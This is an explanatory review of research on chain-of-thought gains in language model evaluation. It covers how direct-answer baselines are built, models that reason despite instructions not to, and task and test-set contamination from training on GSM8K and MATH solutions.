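# Task contamination and step-by-step reasoning in language model evaluation

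## Direct answers, worked solutions and two kinds of contamination

A language model usually does better on a problem that takes several steps if it writes out the steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To measure the benefit, researchers run the same model on the same problems twice, first in a way that elicits the reasoning and then for the answer alone. The chain-of-thought gain is the accuracy of the first run minus the accuracy of the second. This comparison is valid only if the model gives just the answer in the second run, but on mathematics problems many models write out their working anyway. One proposed reason is task contamination, meaning that the training data already contained many problems of the same kind, each followed by its solution, so the model responds to a new problem by writing out a solution even when nothing else prompts it to.

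### One problem, three replies

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The model answered 27, which is wrong, when prompted for only the answer. When prompted for steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left after lunch, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9.

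Now suppose the evaluator adds "give only the final answer", and the model replies "After lunch 3 apples remain, and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9" instead of just "9". A grading script that checks only the final number will mark this reply correct and count it as a direct answer. The reply is an example of spontaneous reasoning, which is working that a model writes out when the prompt forbids it or doesn't mention it.

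A model asked for only a final answer may reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) prints three replies from one open-weight Qwen model to a competition question about dividing 10 by 2/3. When asked for the final answer without any working, the model began by explaining that to divide by a fraction you multiply by its reciprocal, and it reached the right answer after 84 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When asked for step-by-step reasoning, it used 218 tokens and was right again. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the reply off after a few words, the model got the question wrong. So a requested baseline, where the evaluator asks for a bare answer, and a forced baseline, where the evaluator leaves no room for anything else, can give different results for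 the same model on the same question.

Extra words are not always reasoning, though. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives six replies to "42+79=?" that all end in the same answer. One contains only the answer. Of the other five, only two count as reasoning under the paper's criteria, because they contain an inferential step such as a calculation or a deduction. The rest add stock lead-ins, off-topic remarks or a relevant comment without any inference. Length is therefore a convenient but imperfect sign of reasoning, since a short reply can contain a step that a longer one lacks.

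### Where worked solutions can enter training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model only continues text, so after an exam question it may write an answer or another exam question. Many developers then add mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

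Post-training comes next. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with example replies, which teaches it to treat a prompt as a request and reply in the style of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Worked solutions can enter the training data at any of these stages. The pretraining mix in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes textbook collections and mathematical web pages, which are both likely to contain problems followed by their solutions. Mid-training data can be far more targeted. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the open model OLMo 2, describes how early mixes made only of web text led to poor results on mathematics benchmarks. The developers then added the training problems of GSM8K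 (a benchmark described below), a rewritten version of each, and machine-written problems with multi-step solutions. They also generated about 6.5 billion tokens by rewriting an artificial collection of GSM8K-like questions. They added all of this data before instruction tuning. A base model may therefore already have been trained on worked solutions, which complicates using base models to test the contamination explanation.

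The instruction-tuning data set behind *MAmmoTH* (2023), a family of models for mathematics, has 260,000 examples. These include about 7,000 problems each from GSM8K and MATH (the other benchmark described below), with solution steps written by people.

Unlike other training stages, reinforcement learning can encourage a model to show its working without written solutions in the data. The two reinforcement learning data mixes in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) contain 60,000 and 72,000 mathematics prompts, roughly a quarter of each total. Where a program can check the final answer, this kind of training needs only the problem and that answer, and the model generates the working itself. If replies with working are correct more often, training will favour working.

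### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the evidence on spontaneous reasoning comes from two benchmarks, both published with training problems and written solutions.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 7,500 of them for training, and each takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The researchers hired people to write the problems and told them to explain their work as fully as possible, in their own words. The solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets so that a model can use a calculator to evaluate it. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on the full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to output the final answer directly, without the steps, it solved 5.2%.

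The harder MATH dataset, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a full solution ending in a boxed answer. (Ariel and colleagues took their fraction question from MATH-500, a selection of 500 of these problems.) Hendrycks and colleagues meant the solutions for training, and they added a pretraining collection of over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises with solutions and about 5 million computer-generated problems, some with steps. Training on solutions helped, but, surprisingly given later results, their models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered at once. The best accuracy on MATH at that point was 6.9%.

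Training on these problems is fine, since that is what a training set is for, but it is a mistake to evaluate the resulting model as if it were new to the task.

### How the first studies built the comparison

Wei and colleagues put eight solved examples before each test question. In the baseline condition, the examples showed only questions and answers. In the chain-of-thought condition, the same examples also showed the steps, and the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when they replaced the steps with a row of dots or moved them after the answer. The gain came from having real steps before the answer, so a direct-answer condition has to exclude them.

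Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. For the chain-of-thought condition, they started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. For the baseline, they started the reply with an answer cue, "The answer (arabic numerals) is". With an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

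Both designs rely on the direct condition containing no reasoning. Wei and colleagues state this explicitly: "The model gives the answer directly". This was a fair assumption for the models of 2022. Eight examples with bare answers strongly suggest the expected format, and the answer cue stops mid-sentence where a number is due. Kojima and colleagues also scored only the first number in the reply, so if a model had started to show its working, one of the problem's own quantities would usually have been marked as its answer. They also tried opening the reply with "Don't think. Just feel.", and accuracy on MultiArith was 18.8%, about the same as the baseline, so the model was not adding much useful reasoning.

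Researchers kept using the subtraction in settings where the assumption behind it was less likely to hold. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined constrained the direct answer at all. Models also began to write out their working without being asked. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) posed a question about a tower of 32 coloured blocks without adding any instructions. Two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 gave one-line answers, both wrong. ChatGPT set up an equation and solved it to get the correct answer, 20.

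### Two kinds of contamination

One limitation Kojima and colleagues listed was that the public knew little about the training data of the models they used. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, divide the general concern about training data into two kinds of contamination.

Test-set contamination, also called "test data contamination", is the presence of a benchmark's test examples and their labels in the training data. The term is also used more loosely when the training data contains the questions without their answers. Contamination could easily happen with the MATH benchmark, because many of its problems are on a public website for competition mathematics. A developer who collects web text on a large scale may pick up a page containing one of the 5,000 test problems and its solution.

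Task contamination occurs when a model's training data includes examples of the task it is tested on, though not necessarily the test questions. Testing such a model is not "zero-shot", in the sense that the model has seen no examples of the task, even if the prompt contains none. GPT-4 is the clearest documented case. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had mixed problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets into the model's training data. It checked for the GSM8K test set and found no sign of it, but still advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

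Li and Flanigan count an input as task contamination only if the training data pair it with its output. They tested classification tasks and one task of writing database queries, and deliberately left out GSM8K, so the output was typically a short label with no working. A training set of word problems with bare answers would also be task contamination by their definition, but it would probably teach a model to give bare answers, as Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to do. The contamination explanation of written reasoning therefore requires training data that pair problems with worked solutions.

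Contamination could give a model the answer to a question, the particular solution, or only a tendency to follow problems of that sort with a solution. A model that has stored "9" for the cafeteria problem can produce it with no working, which raises its direct-answer score without any spontaneous reasoning. A model that has stored the solution can reproduce the steps for 23 apples but should fail if someone changes the number to 31. A model with only the tendency will write steps for 31 apples just as readily as for 23, and whether they are correct depends on how well it calculates. Test-set contamination can supply any of the three. Task contamination without the test questions can supply only the tendency, along with a lot of practice, because the answers and solutions to those questions were not in the training data.

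Practice on similar questions matters. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. They suggest that the fourth question may still demand reasoning, while the 10,001st may need little more than completing a familiar pattern. This claim is about how the model arrives at its answer, not whether it writes out the steps unasked. A model could habitually write out its steps and still work out each one.

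Chen and colleagues recorded a reply that shows how hard it is to tell these apart from outside the model. They asked ChatGPT, again with no instruction, how many punches a boxer throws in a fight, and it wrote out the multiplication with each calculation repeated inside double angle brackets. GSM8K's solutions mark calculations this way, but people writing for each other don't, so it's difficult to see where the model could have picked up the marks except from text in that format. But we can't tell from the reply alone whether ChatGPT had stored this solution or had only learned what such solutions look like.

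Three things could explain why language models write out their reasoning on mathematics problems when nobody has asked for it, or when the prompt tells them to leave it out. The first is task contamination, meaning that worked solutions followed problems of this kind so often in the training data that the problem alone is enough to prompt the model to write one. The second is that post-training gives models a general habit of explaining themselves on any subject, and mathematics offers a lot to explain. The third is that models have learned a general skill of writing steps wherever a question is hard enough for steps to help, including on kinds of problem that their training data never paired with a solution.

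## How models respond when told not to reason

Several groups have noticed that models often reason step by step even when told not to, and any explanation of spontaneous reasoning has to account for this. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) mentions that a Llama model sometimes wrote out its steps after the prompt "Please only provide the final answer". When Ariel and colleagues forbade any working, 29 open-weight models still gave long replies a third of the time.

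Lei and colleagues have made the closest study of the problem. They use "thinking inertia" for two observations together: models keep writing out inferences under settings and instructions meant to prevent it, and they do so more often as the range of possible answers widens. (*AlphaOne* (2025) had earlier used "slow thinking inertia" for something narrower, reasoning models that carry on after software ends their thinking phase.)

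### Six models, six benchmarks, six conditions

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning in a separate block before the visible reply. Lei and colleagues chose six models that let the user turn this mode off or down: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", and Google warns in its documentation that this "does not guarantee that thinking is off".

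The six benchmarks cover three answer formats. BoolQ and StrategyQA ask yes/no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and GSM8K and MATH ask open questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box. The conditions differed in the thinking setting and in what else the researchers added:

- Thinking on: nothing added.
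- Thinking off: nothing added.
- Step by step: thinking off, plus "Think step by step."
- Soft ban: thinking off, plus an instruction that allowed a very short lead-in but no explanation.
- Strict ban: thinking off, plus "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
- Prefilled answer: thinking off, with the model's reply already begun as "The answer is" and an open box.

The thinking-off condition contains no instruction against reasoning, so a model that shows its working there is not disobeying one. Only the two bans test whether a model follows such an instruction.

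### Measuring reasoning in a reply

A disabled thinking mode, a missing thinking block and a short reply are all unreliable signs that a model did not reason, though researchers often rely on them. With thinking mode off, a model can put the same reasoning in its ordinary reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Qwen3 models, though the sample prompt printed in the paper asks for step-by-step reasoning.

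Reply length is a more reliable sign that a model didn't reason than that it did. Ariel and colleagues found a reasoning step in at most 1% of replies of 16 tokens or fewer, and in 44% to 68% of longer replies, depending on the benchmark.

Lei and colleagues therefore looked at the content. They split each reply into the final answer and the visible text before it, and computed two rates over all the replies in a condition:

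- The Empty-Thinking Rate is the percentage of replies that consist of a readable answer in its box and nothing else of substance, before or after.
- The Explicit Inference Rate is the percentage of replies in which the text before the answer contains at least one inferential step that addresses the question, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. A shallow or mistaken step still counts.

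The two rates need not add up to 100%. On a question about American military spending, Qwen3-235B wrote "The correct answer is:" and then the right letter. That reply is not empty, but it contains no inference either, so it counts towards neither rate. (A third measure scores how closely the text relates to the question. A mere paraphrase can score highly on it, so the conclusions about reasoning rest on the other two.)

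GPT-5.5 judged which replies contained an inference. It received only the question and the text before the answer, with no information about the model, the condition or whether the answer was right. It had to choose one of five labels (generic or off-topic, paraphrase, relevant but not inferential, explicit reasoning, unclear) and quote the words that supported its choice.

To check the judge, GPT-5.5, the researchers drew 600 replies from the thinking-off and strict-ban conditions, 100 for each benchmark. Five people independently labelled the 402 that had any text before the answer. Their labels for whether a reply contained explicit inference matched GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average. That figure slightly overstates agreement because it includes the 198 empty replies, on which disagreement was impossible. Without them, agreement was about 98%. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different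 developer, then relabelled the full set of replies and produced nearly the same rates, so the measurement of visible reasoning looks sound.

### What the strict ban changed

When the tested models had thinking off, GPT-5.5 labelled 5.15% of replies to yes/no questions, 45.57% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.69% of replies to open mathematics problems as containing explicit inference. Under the strict ban on reasoning, the rates were 0.12%, 5.39% and 62.00%. The ban had little effect on accuracy for yes/no questions and a modest effect for multiple choice. On mathematics, accuracy fell by about 15 points on average across the five models whose thinking mode turns off completely, even though most replies still contained explicit inference.

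That average is not representative of any of the five models. The table shows how often each model gave a bare answer under the strict ban and how many percentage points its accuracy changed from the thinking-off condition.

| Model | Bare answers, GSM8K | Accuracy change, GSM8K | Bare answers, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
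| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Models lost much more accuracy when they followed the instruction not to reason. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept reasoning in 98% and 99% of their replies and lost almost no accuracy. GPT-5.4 gave bare answers nearly every time and lost more than 20 points on both benchmarks. Qwen3-32B mostly complied on GSM8K, where its accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 44.4%, but mostly didn't on MATH, where it lost far less. Model size doesn't explain which models complied, since the smallest and largest Qwen models behaved alike and the middle one differently.

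Gemini does not fit this pattern. It gave no strictly bare answers in any format, and its accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks rose by 11 and 12.6 points under the ban. The ban's effect is hard to determine because Gemini's thinking was only reduced rather than turned off.

The 62% also depends on the mix of models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B answered all 6,319 problems in the two mathematics benchmarks, while the other four models answered 2,000 each, so those two gave about three-fifths of the replies. Weighting each model equally would give about 51%, based on a calculation from the published rates and sample sizes. That is still a lot of reasoning under an explicit ban, but a different choice of models could have produced a very different number.

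The stricter wording did not always have the stronger effect. Qwen3-4B lost 9 points on GSM8K and 11 on MATH under the soft ban, but none under the strict ban. Qwen3-32B scored 36.9% on MATH under the soft ban and 66.1% under the strict ban. An evaluator who tries one phrasing and sees no change in accuracy has therefore learned little about what the model can do without step-by-step reasoning.

The step-by-step condition instead asked models to reason. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B gave bare answers to 98.1% of BoolQ questions. Adding "Think step by step" reduced this to 2.3% but hardly changed accuracy. The model could reason in writing about yes/no questions, but unlike on mathematics problems, it did not do so by default. GPT-5.4 was again the main exception, still giving mostly bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions when the prompt asked for steps.

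### Mathematics or open questions?

GSM8K and MATH are the only open-ended benchmarks in the study and the only ones devoted to mathematics, so the comparison so far doesn't show whether models keep reasoning because the questions are mathematical or because they aren't multiple choice.

MMLU helps separate the effect of subject from that of format, because all its questions have four options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to 95.5% of the humanities questions but only 36.4% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), although it was much more accurate on the STEM questions (91.3% against 71.6%). The rate of bare answers varied even more between individual subjects, from 100% in sociology and 98.7% in marketing to 3.7% in elementary mathematics and zero in high-school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. It was only 7.9% in formal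 logic, which is one of MMLU's humanities subjects. Questions that require calculation or deduction seem to prompt written steps even when they are multiple-choice.

Qwen3-32B could answer most elementary mathematics questions without writing anything first. By default, it wrote some text before nearly every answer and got 97.6% right. Under the strict ban, it gave only an answer to 99.7% of the questions and still got 89.4% right, so the extra text may have helped with about one question in twelve.

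Whether a response includes reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to all 895 of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions, while Qwen3-4B did so for none of them.

The other way to separate mathematics from format is to keep the question and change the form of the answer. Lei and colleagues took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and wrote each in multiple-choice, yes/no and open form. One question was to find the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. The multiple-choice form listed 2500, 2, 50 and 25 as options, the yes/no form was to say whether 50 is correct, and the open form gave no candidate answers. Under the strict ban, Qwen3-32B answered the first two with only "C" and "yes", but worked through the open form with the Pythagorean theorem.

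Across the whole set, Qwen3-32B gave these results:

| Form of the question | Explicit inference, thinking off | Bare answers, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking off | Bare answers, strict ban | Accuracy, strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 36.90% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 86.95% | 10.5% | 77.8% | 94.1% | 52.9% |
| Open | 90.14% | 0% | 52.6% | 82.7% | 40.4% |

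Format affects how often models reason explicitly, even on the same underlying problem, but nearly all of the difference is between checking one proposed answer and every other format. Offering four or more options reduced explicit inference by only three points compared with offering none. The gap between the multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks was much larger (45.57% and 99.69%), which suggests that a good part of it came from the subject matter.

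The yes/no effect may also be specific to this model. When Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same rewritten questions, its share of bare answers rose only from 3.7% in multiple-choice form to 12.1% in yes/no form.

Accuracy is harder to compare across the rows. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right, and the open form requires the exact number, so a rounding error that would still have led to the right option counts as wrong. Comparisons within a row are safer. The strict ban barely lowered accuracy on BoolQ and StrategyQA, but on the yes/no form of the rewritten numerical questions it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 21, even though the reply needed only one word. Models lose little accuracy by answering yes/no questions without working when the questions don't involve a calculation.

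### Starting the answer for the model

An evaluator can begin the model's answer instead of asking for a bare one. Lei and colleagues did this with the three Qwen models and DeepSeek. They left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini because they could not confirm that those services let a model continue a reply someone else had started. The models could continue for up to 8,192 tokens, unlike in a forced baseline, and the researchers scored only the first boxed answer.

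Average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell 51 points, from 83.78% with thinking off to 32.76% with the start of the answer prefilled. It fell by about 18 points on multiple-choice questions and 9 on yes/no questions. The change was especially large for Qwen3-235B, which had reasoned through almost every problem under the strict ban. With the prefill, it gave bare answers to 94.45% of the mathematics problems and got 40.65% right, so its written steps had evidently helped it solve them.

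The opening words had this effect only in the model's own reply. When the same words came at the end of the user's message, all three Qwen models went back to working through every GSM8K and MATH problem, with about the same accuracy as in the thinking-off condition.

Models sometimes reasoned even when told not to. For one GSM8K problem, Qwen3-235B wrote a whole calculation in the answer box, "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160". When asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, the same model answered yes, compared the sizes, and then corrected its answer to no. Qwen3-4B gave an answer and then reasoned explicitly in 98.9% of its replies to mathematics problems, and that first answer was right only 18.6% of the time. Across the four models, about one in six mathematics replies later gave a boxed answer that differed from the first, counting differences in how the answer was written.

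The researchers removed the first box before measuring inference, so they missed any calculation inside it. DeepSeek left the first box empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable in a third of its replies, which all count as wrong. This explains much of the apparent loss on yes/no questions, where DeepSeek scored 56% and the Qwen models scored between 77% and 84%. It doesn't explain the loss on mathematics, because the Qwen models almost never had this problem and all scored below 41% there. The condition also used smaller samples for two of the Qwen models and a different version of DeepSeek, so the exact differences from the other conditions are somewhat uncertain.

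### Hidden computation and training data

Lei and colleagues make claims only about visible text. A model that gives a bare answer has written no steps, but it may have done some of the computation internally. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do this way. With prompts and output formats that prevented written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. Some of these questions test recall, so the figure doesn't measure reasoning alone. Still, given this result, it is unsurprising that Qwen3-32B could solve 44% of GSM8K while giving mostly bare answers.

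The study also did not examine what any of the six models had trained on. Lei and colleagues suggest that answering open questions may need more intermediate computation than choosing between given answers, which would explain why models kept reasoning when told not to and why they lost accuracy when they stopped. But training data that paired mathematics problems with worked solutions and yes/no questions with one-word answers could produce much the same pattern. The need for computation also does not fully explain the elementary mathematics results, where Qwen3-32B wrote something before nearly every answer by default but could get almost nine in ten right without doing so.

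## The view that models were trained on these tasks with their solutions

Task contamination offers a simple explanation for why Qwen3-32B wrote something before answering even easy mathematics questions. If worked solutions almost always followed such problems in the training data, the model would have learned to write out a solution even when a problem doesn't need one.

### How a problem can act as a request for steps

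Pretraining teaches a model to favour whatever usually followed similar text. The question "How many apples does the cafeteria have now?" could be followed by "9" or by working that begins "After lunch". In textbooks and GSM8K, questions are mostly followed by working, while in lists of trivia questions they are mostly followed by short answers. So the kind of question can be enough to make a model write a worked solution without any instruction.

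The first few words of a reply strongly affect the rest. In a written solution, one step usually leads to another, so once the model has written "After lunch", more steps become very likely. A number usually follows "The answer is" and an open box. This would explain why Qwen3-235B, which reasoned through almost every problem under the strict ban, mostly gave bare answers when Lei and colleagues started its reply that way.

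An instruction such as "give only the final answer" has to overcome the model's existing tendency. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on the starting point. Take the odds to be the chance of a worked solution divided by the chance of a bare answer. Then:

odds with the instruction = odds without it × (chance of seeing the instruction before a worked solution ÷ chance of seeing it before a bare answer)

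Suppose the instruction cuts the odds tenfold. A model that starts at 19 to 1 in favour of a solution ends at 1.9 to 1, so about 66% of its replies still contain steps. A model that starts at 1 to 1 ends at 0.1 to 1, or about 9%. The instruction has the same effect on both models, but an evaluator who saw only the replies might conclude that the first was bad at following instructions. The instruction would have to cut the first model's odds 190-fold to bring it down to 9% as well.

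In the averages from Lei and colleagues, 99.69% of replies to mathematics problems contained explicit inference with thinking off, or odds of about 320 to 1. Under the strict ban the rate was 62%, or about 1.6 to 1, so the ban cut the odds roughly 200-fold. On multiple-choice questions it cut the odds only about 15-fold, but they started below 1 to 1, and just 5% of replies still contained reasoning. More mathematics replies kept their reasoning because the models started much further from a bare answer, not because the ban was weaker there. These multiples are rough, because they pool models that behaved very differently, and they also show that an instruction's strength is not fixed.

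The arithmetic is the same wherever the starting odds come from. Odds of 320 to 1 could come from worked solutions in the training data, from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or from a general tendency to explain.

There is some direct evidence that models reproduce the form of their training text even when this doesn't improve their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, describes a trial in which the developers left special chat markers in some of the mid-training data. The resulting base model put the same markers into its test answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43% to 0, mainly because the grading script could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02%. The trial concerned formatting rather than reasoning, but it shows how easily a model can carry a pattern from its training data into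 test answers that don't require it.

### ChatGPT on twelve data sets

Chen and colleagues were the first to state the contamination explanation clearly, in 2023. They tested ChatGPT on 12 data sets with three kinds of prompt. In the answer-cue condition, they followed the question with words such as "the answer (Arabic numerals) is". In the no-instruction condition, they gave ChatGPT only the question, then put its reply into a second prompt with the answer cue to get a final answer. The step-by-step condition also had two stages, with "Let's think step by step" added to the question.

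The table shows accuracy in percent. The GPT-3 columns cover only two of the conditions because Chen and colleagues report no GPT-3 scores without an instruction.

| Data set | GPT-3, answer cue | GPT-3, step by step | ChatGPT, answer cue | ChatGPT, no instruction | ChatGPT, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
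| AQuA | 22.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Last letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| Dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
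| Shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |

The first six data sets are arithmetic. On GSM8K, ChatGPT did slightly better with no instruction than with the step-by-step instruction, and far better than with the answer cue. Chen and colleagues explain that ChatGPT was already writing out its steps, so asking for them added nothing. On four of the six sets, the step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy compared with no instruction.

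Last-letter concatenation gave the opposite result. The task is to take the last letter of each word in a name and join them. ChatGPT got 70.4% right when asked to go step by step, but only 2.6% with no instruction (3.2% in the paper's chart) and 1.0% with the answer cue. Writing out the steps helped enormously, but ChatGPT apparently didn't do so unless asked. The shuffled-objects task was similar. In one printed example, three people holding coloured balls make a series of swaps, and the question is which ball one of them ends up with. ChatGPT picked a wrong option without showing any steps when given no instruction, but tracked each swap and answered correctly when asked to go step by step.

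The last-letter result is probably the best evidence in the study for the contamination view. If ChatGPT had learned to write steps wherever they help, it should have written them here. The answer is also open-ended, so a multiple-choice format can't explain the lack of steps.

Chen and colleagues propose that ChatGPT's instruction tuning included most of the arithmetic tasks, each with an instruction to reason step by step. They suggest that the model memorised the link between this kind of question and that instruction, so it reasons step by step even when the instruction is missing. If an explicit instruction to reason doesn't improve results on a data set, they argue, the model may have trained on that data set, and an outsider could therefore learn about secret training data by trying different prompts. They describe all this as conjecture that needs more rigorous tests.

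There was a precedent for the kind of training Chen and colleagues had in mind. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) lists nine data sets with written reasoning in Flan, a large public collection of instruction-tuning data. They include GSM8K, AQuA and StrategyQA, which are also among the 12 data sets that Chen and colleagues tested. This makes their guess about ChatGPT's training more plausible, though it isn't evidence of what OpenAI did.

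### The angle brackets

The reply about the boxer's punches ties ChatGPT more closely to one data set, GSM8K. ChatGPT wrote "25*3=<<25*3=75>>75 punches", and a GSM8K solution printed by Cobbe and colleagues contains "3*12= <<3*12=36>>36 sodas". Apart from a space, the format is identical. Each gives the calculation, repeats it with its result in double angle brackets, and then gives the result with its unit.

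Cobbe and colleagues later added these brackets to GSM8K's human-written solutions, using a mixture of fixed rules and a language model. The brackets were ordinary text in training, so a model trained on the solutions would learn to write them even if it lacked the calculator they were meant for, as ChatGPT presumably did.

The end of the reply doesn't match GSM8K, however. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023), which converts several arithmetic data sets to a common format, prints a GSM8K solution that ends with four hash marks and the number 72. ChatGPT put its final answer, 375, in a box, as the solutions in MATH do. So it wasn't reproducing a complete GSM8K solution in its original form. It may have blended the two formats, or been trained on a version of GSM8K that someone had already converted.

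Another detail counts against the particular mechanism that Chen and colleagues suggest. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the same question, ChatGPT explained the calculation in ordinary prose, with no angle brackets. If instruction tuning had paired GSM8K's solutions with that instruction, adding the instruction should have made the brackets more likely. The two replies fit better with training data in which the solutions came straight after the problems. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single question with one reply per condition.

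A reply without brackets, however, is only weak evidence that a model has not seen GSM8K, because some copies of the data set leave them out. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, discovered this by accident. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a copy of OLMo 2's mid-training mathematics data that included GSM8K test questions, with solutions that had no brackets. On a standard version of the test whose prompt contained brackets, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison, although leaked test questions would be expected to raise its score. It did much better on the same questions when the brackets were removed. Marin concluded that the brackets disrupted the model's answers because they were so unexpected after training on solutions without them.

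The developers of Olmo 3 also found all of GSM8K in some of their data, and their model did slightly better after they removed it. They cite Marin's explanation. These cases support the idea that models learn what normally surrounds a problem, including the punctuation. But they also suggest that the association can be narrower than a general one between word problems and solutions, since a small change in format was enough to interfere with it.

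### Training data that developers have described

OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, but it has disclosed that it used these benchmarks soon afterwards to train GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, problems from GSM8K and MATH made up a tiny fraction of the training data, and OpenAI held some of them back, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen a given problem. A check of 1,000 sampled examples found about 1% overlap with GSM8K's test questions, though the matching method could produce false positives. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K.

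Chen and colleagues cite this disclosure to support their explanation and add that OpenAI used chain-of-thought prompting. But OpenAI mentions using that prompting when testing GPT-4 on GSM8K, not when training it. OpenAI also included the benchmark data in pretraining, whereas Chen and colleagues blame instruction tuning. The report doesn't describe the format of the data, although leaving out the solutions would be odd when the stated purpose was to improve mathematical reasoning.

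It is much easier to see what a model was trained on when its developers publish the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that GSM8K's own training problems supplied about 2.7 million tokens of OLMo 2's mid-training data. The rewritten collection of GSM8K-like questions was more than 2,000 times as large, and the mathematics data totaled 10.7 billion tokens. A search for only GSM8K's own problems would therefore miss nearly all of the similar problems the model trained on.

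Other language models wrote much of this material. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on OLMo 2's published data, names GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model among them. So a new model can learn an older model's style of writing solutions, even if its developers never add a benchmark to the training data themselves.

Olmo 3's developers went further. They reused the whole mathematics collection from OLMo 2 and generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They wrote solutions to the new problems as computer programs and added plain-English conversations about the solutions. Mathematics made up about 19% of the 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and long reasoning traces from other models made up another 8%. In a short trial, training on about half of the OLMo 2 collection raised accuracy by 38.2 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH.

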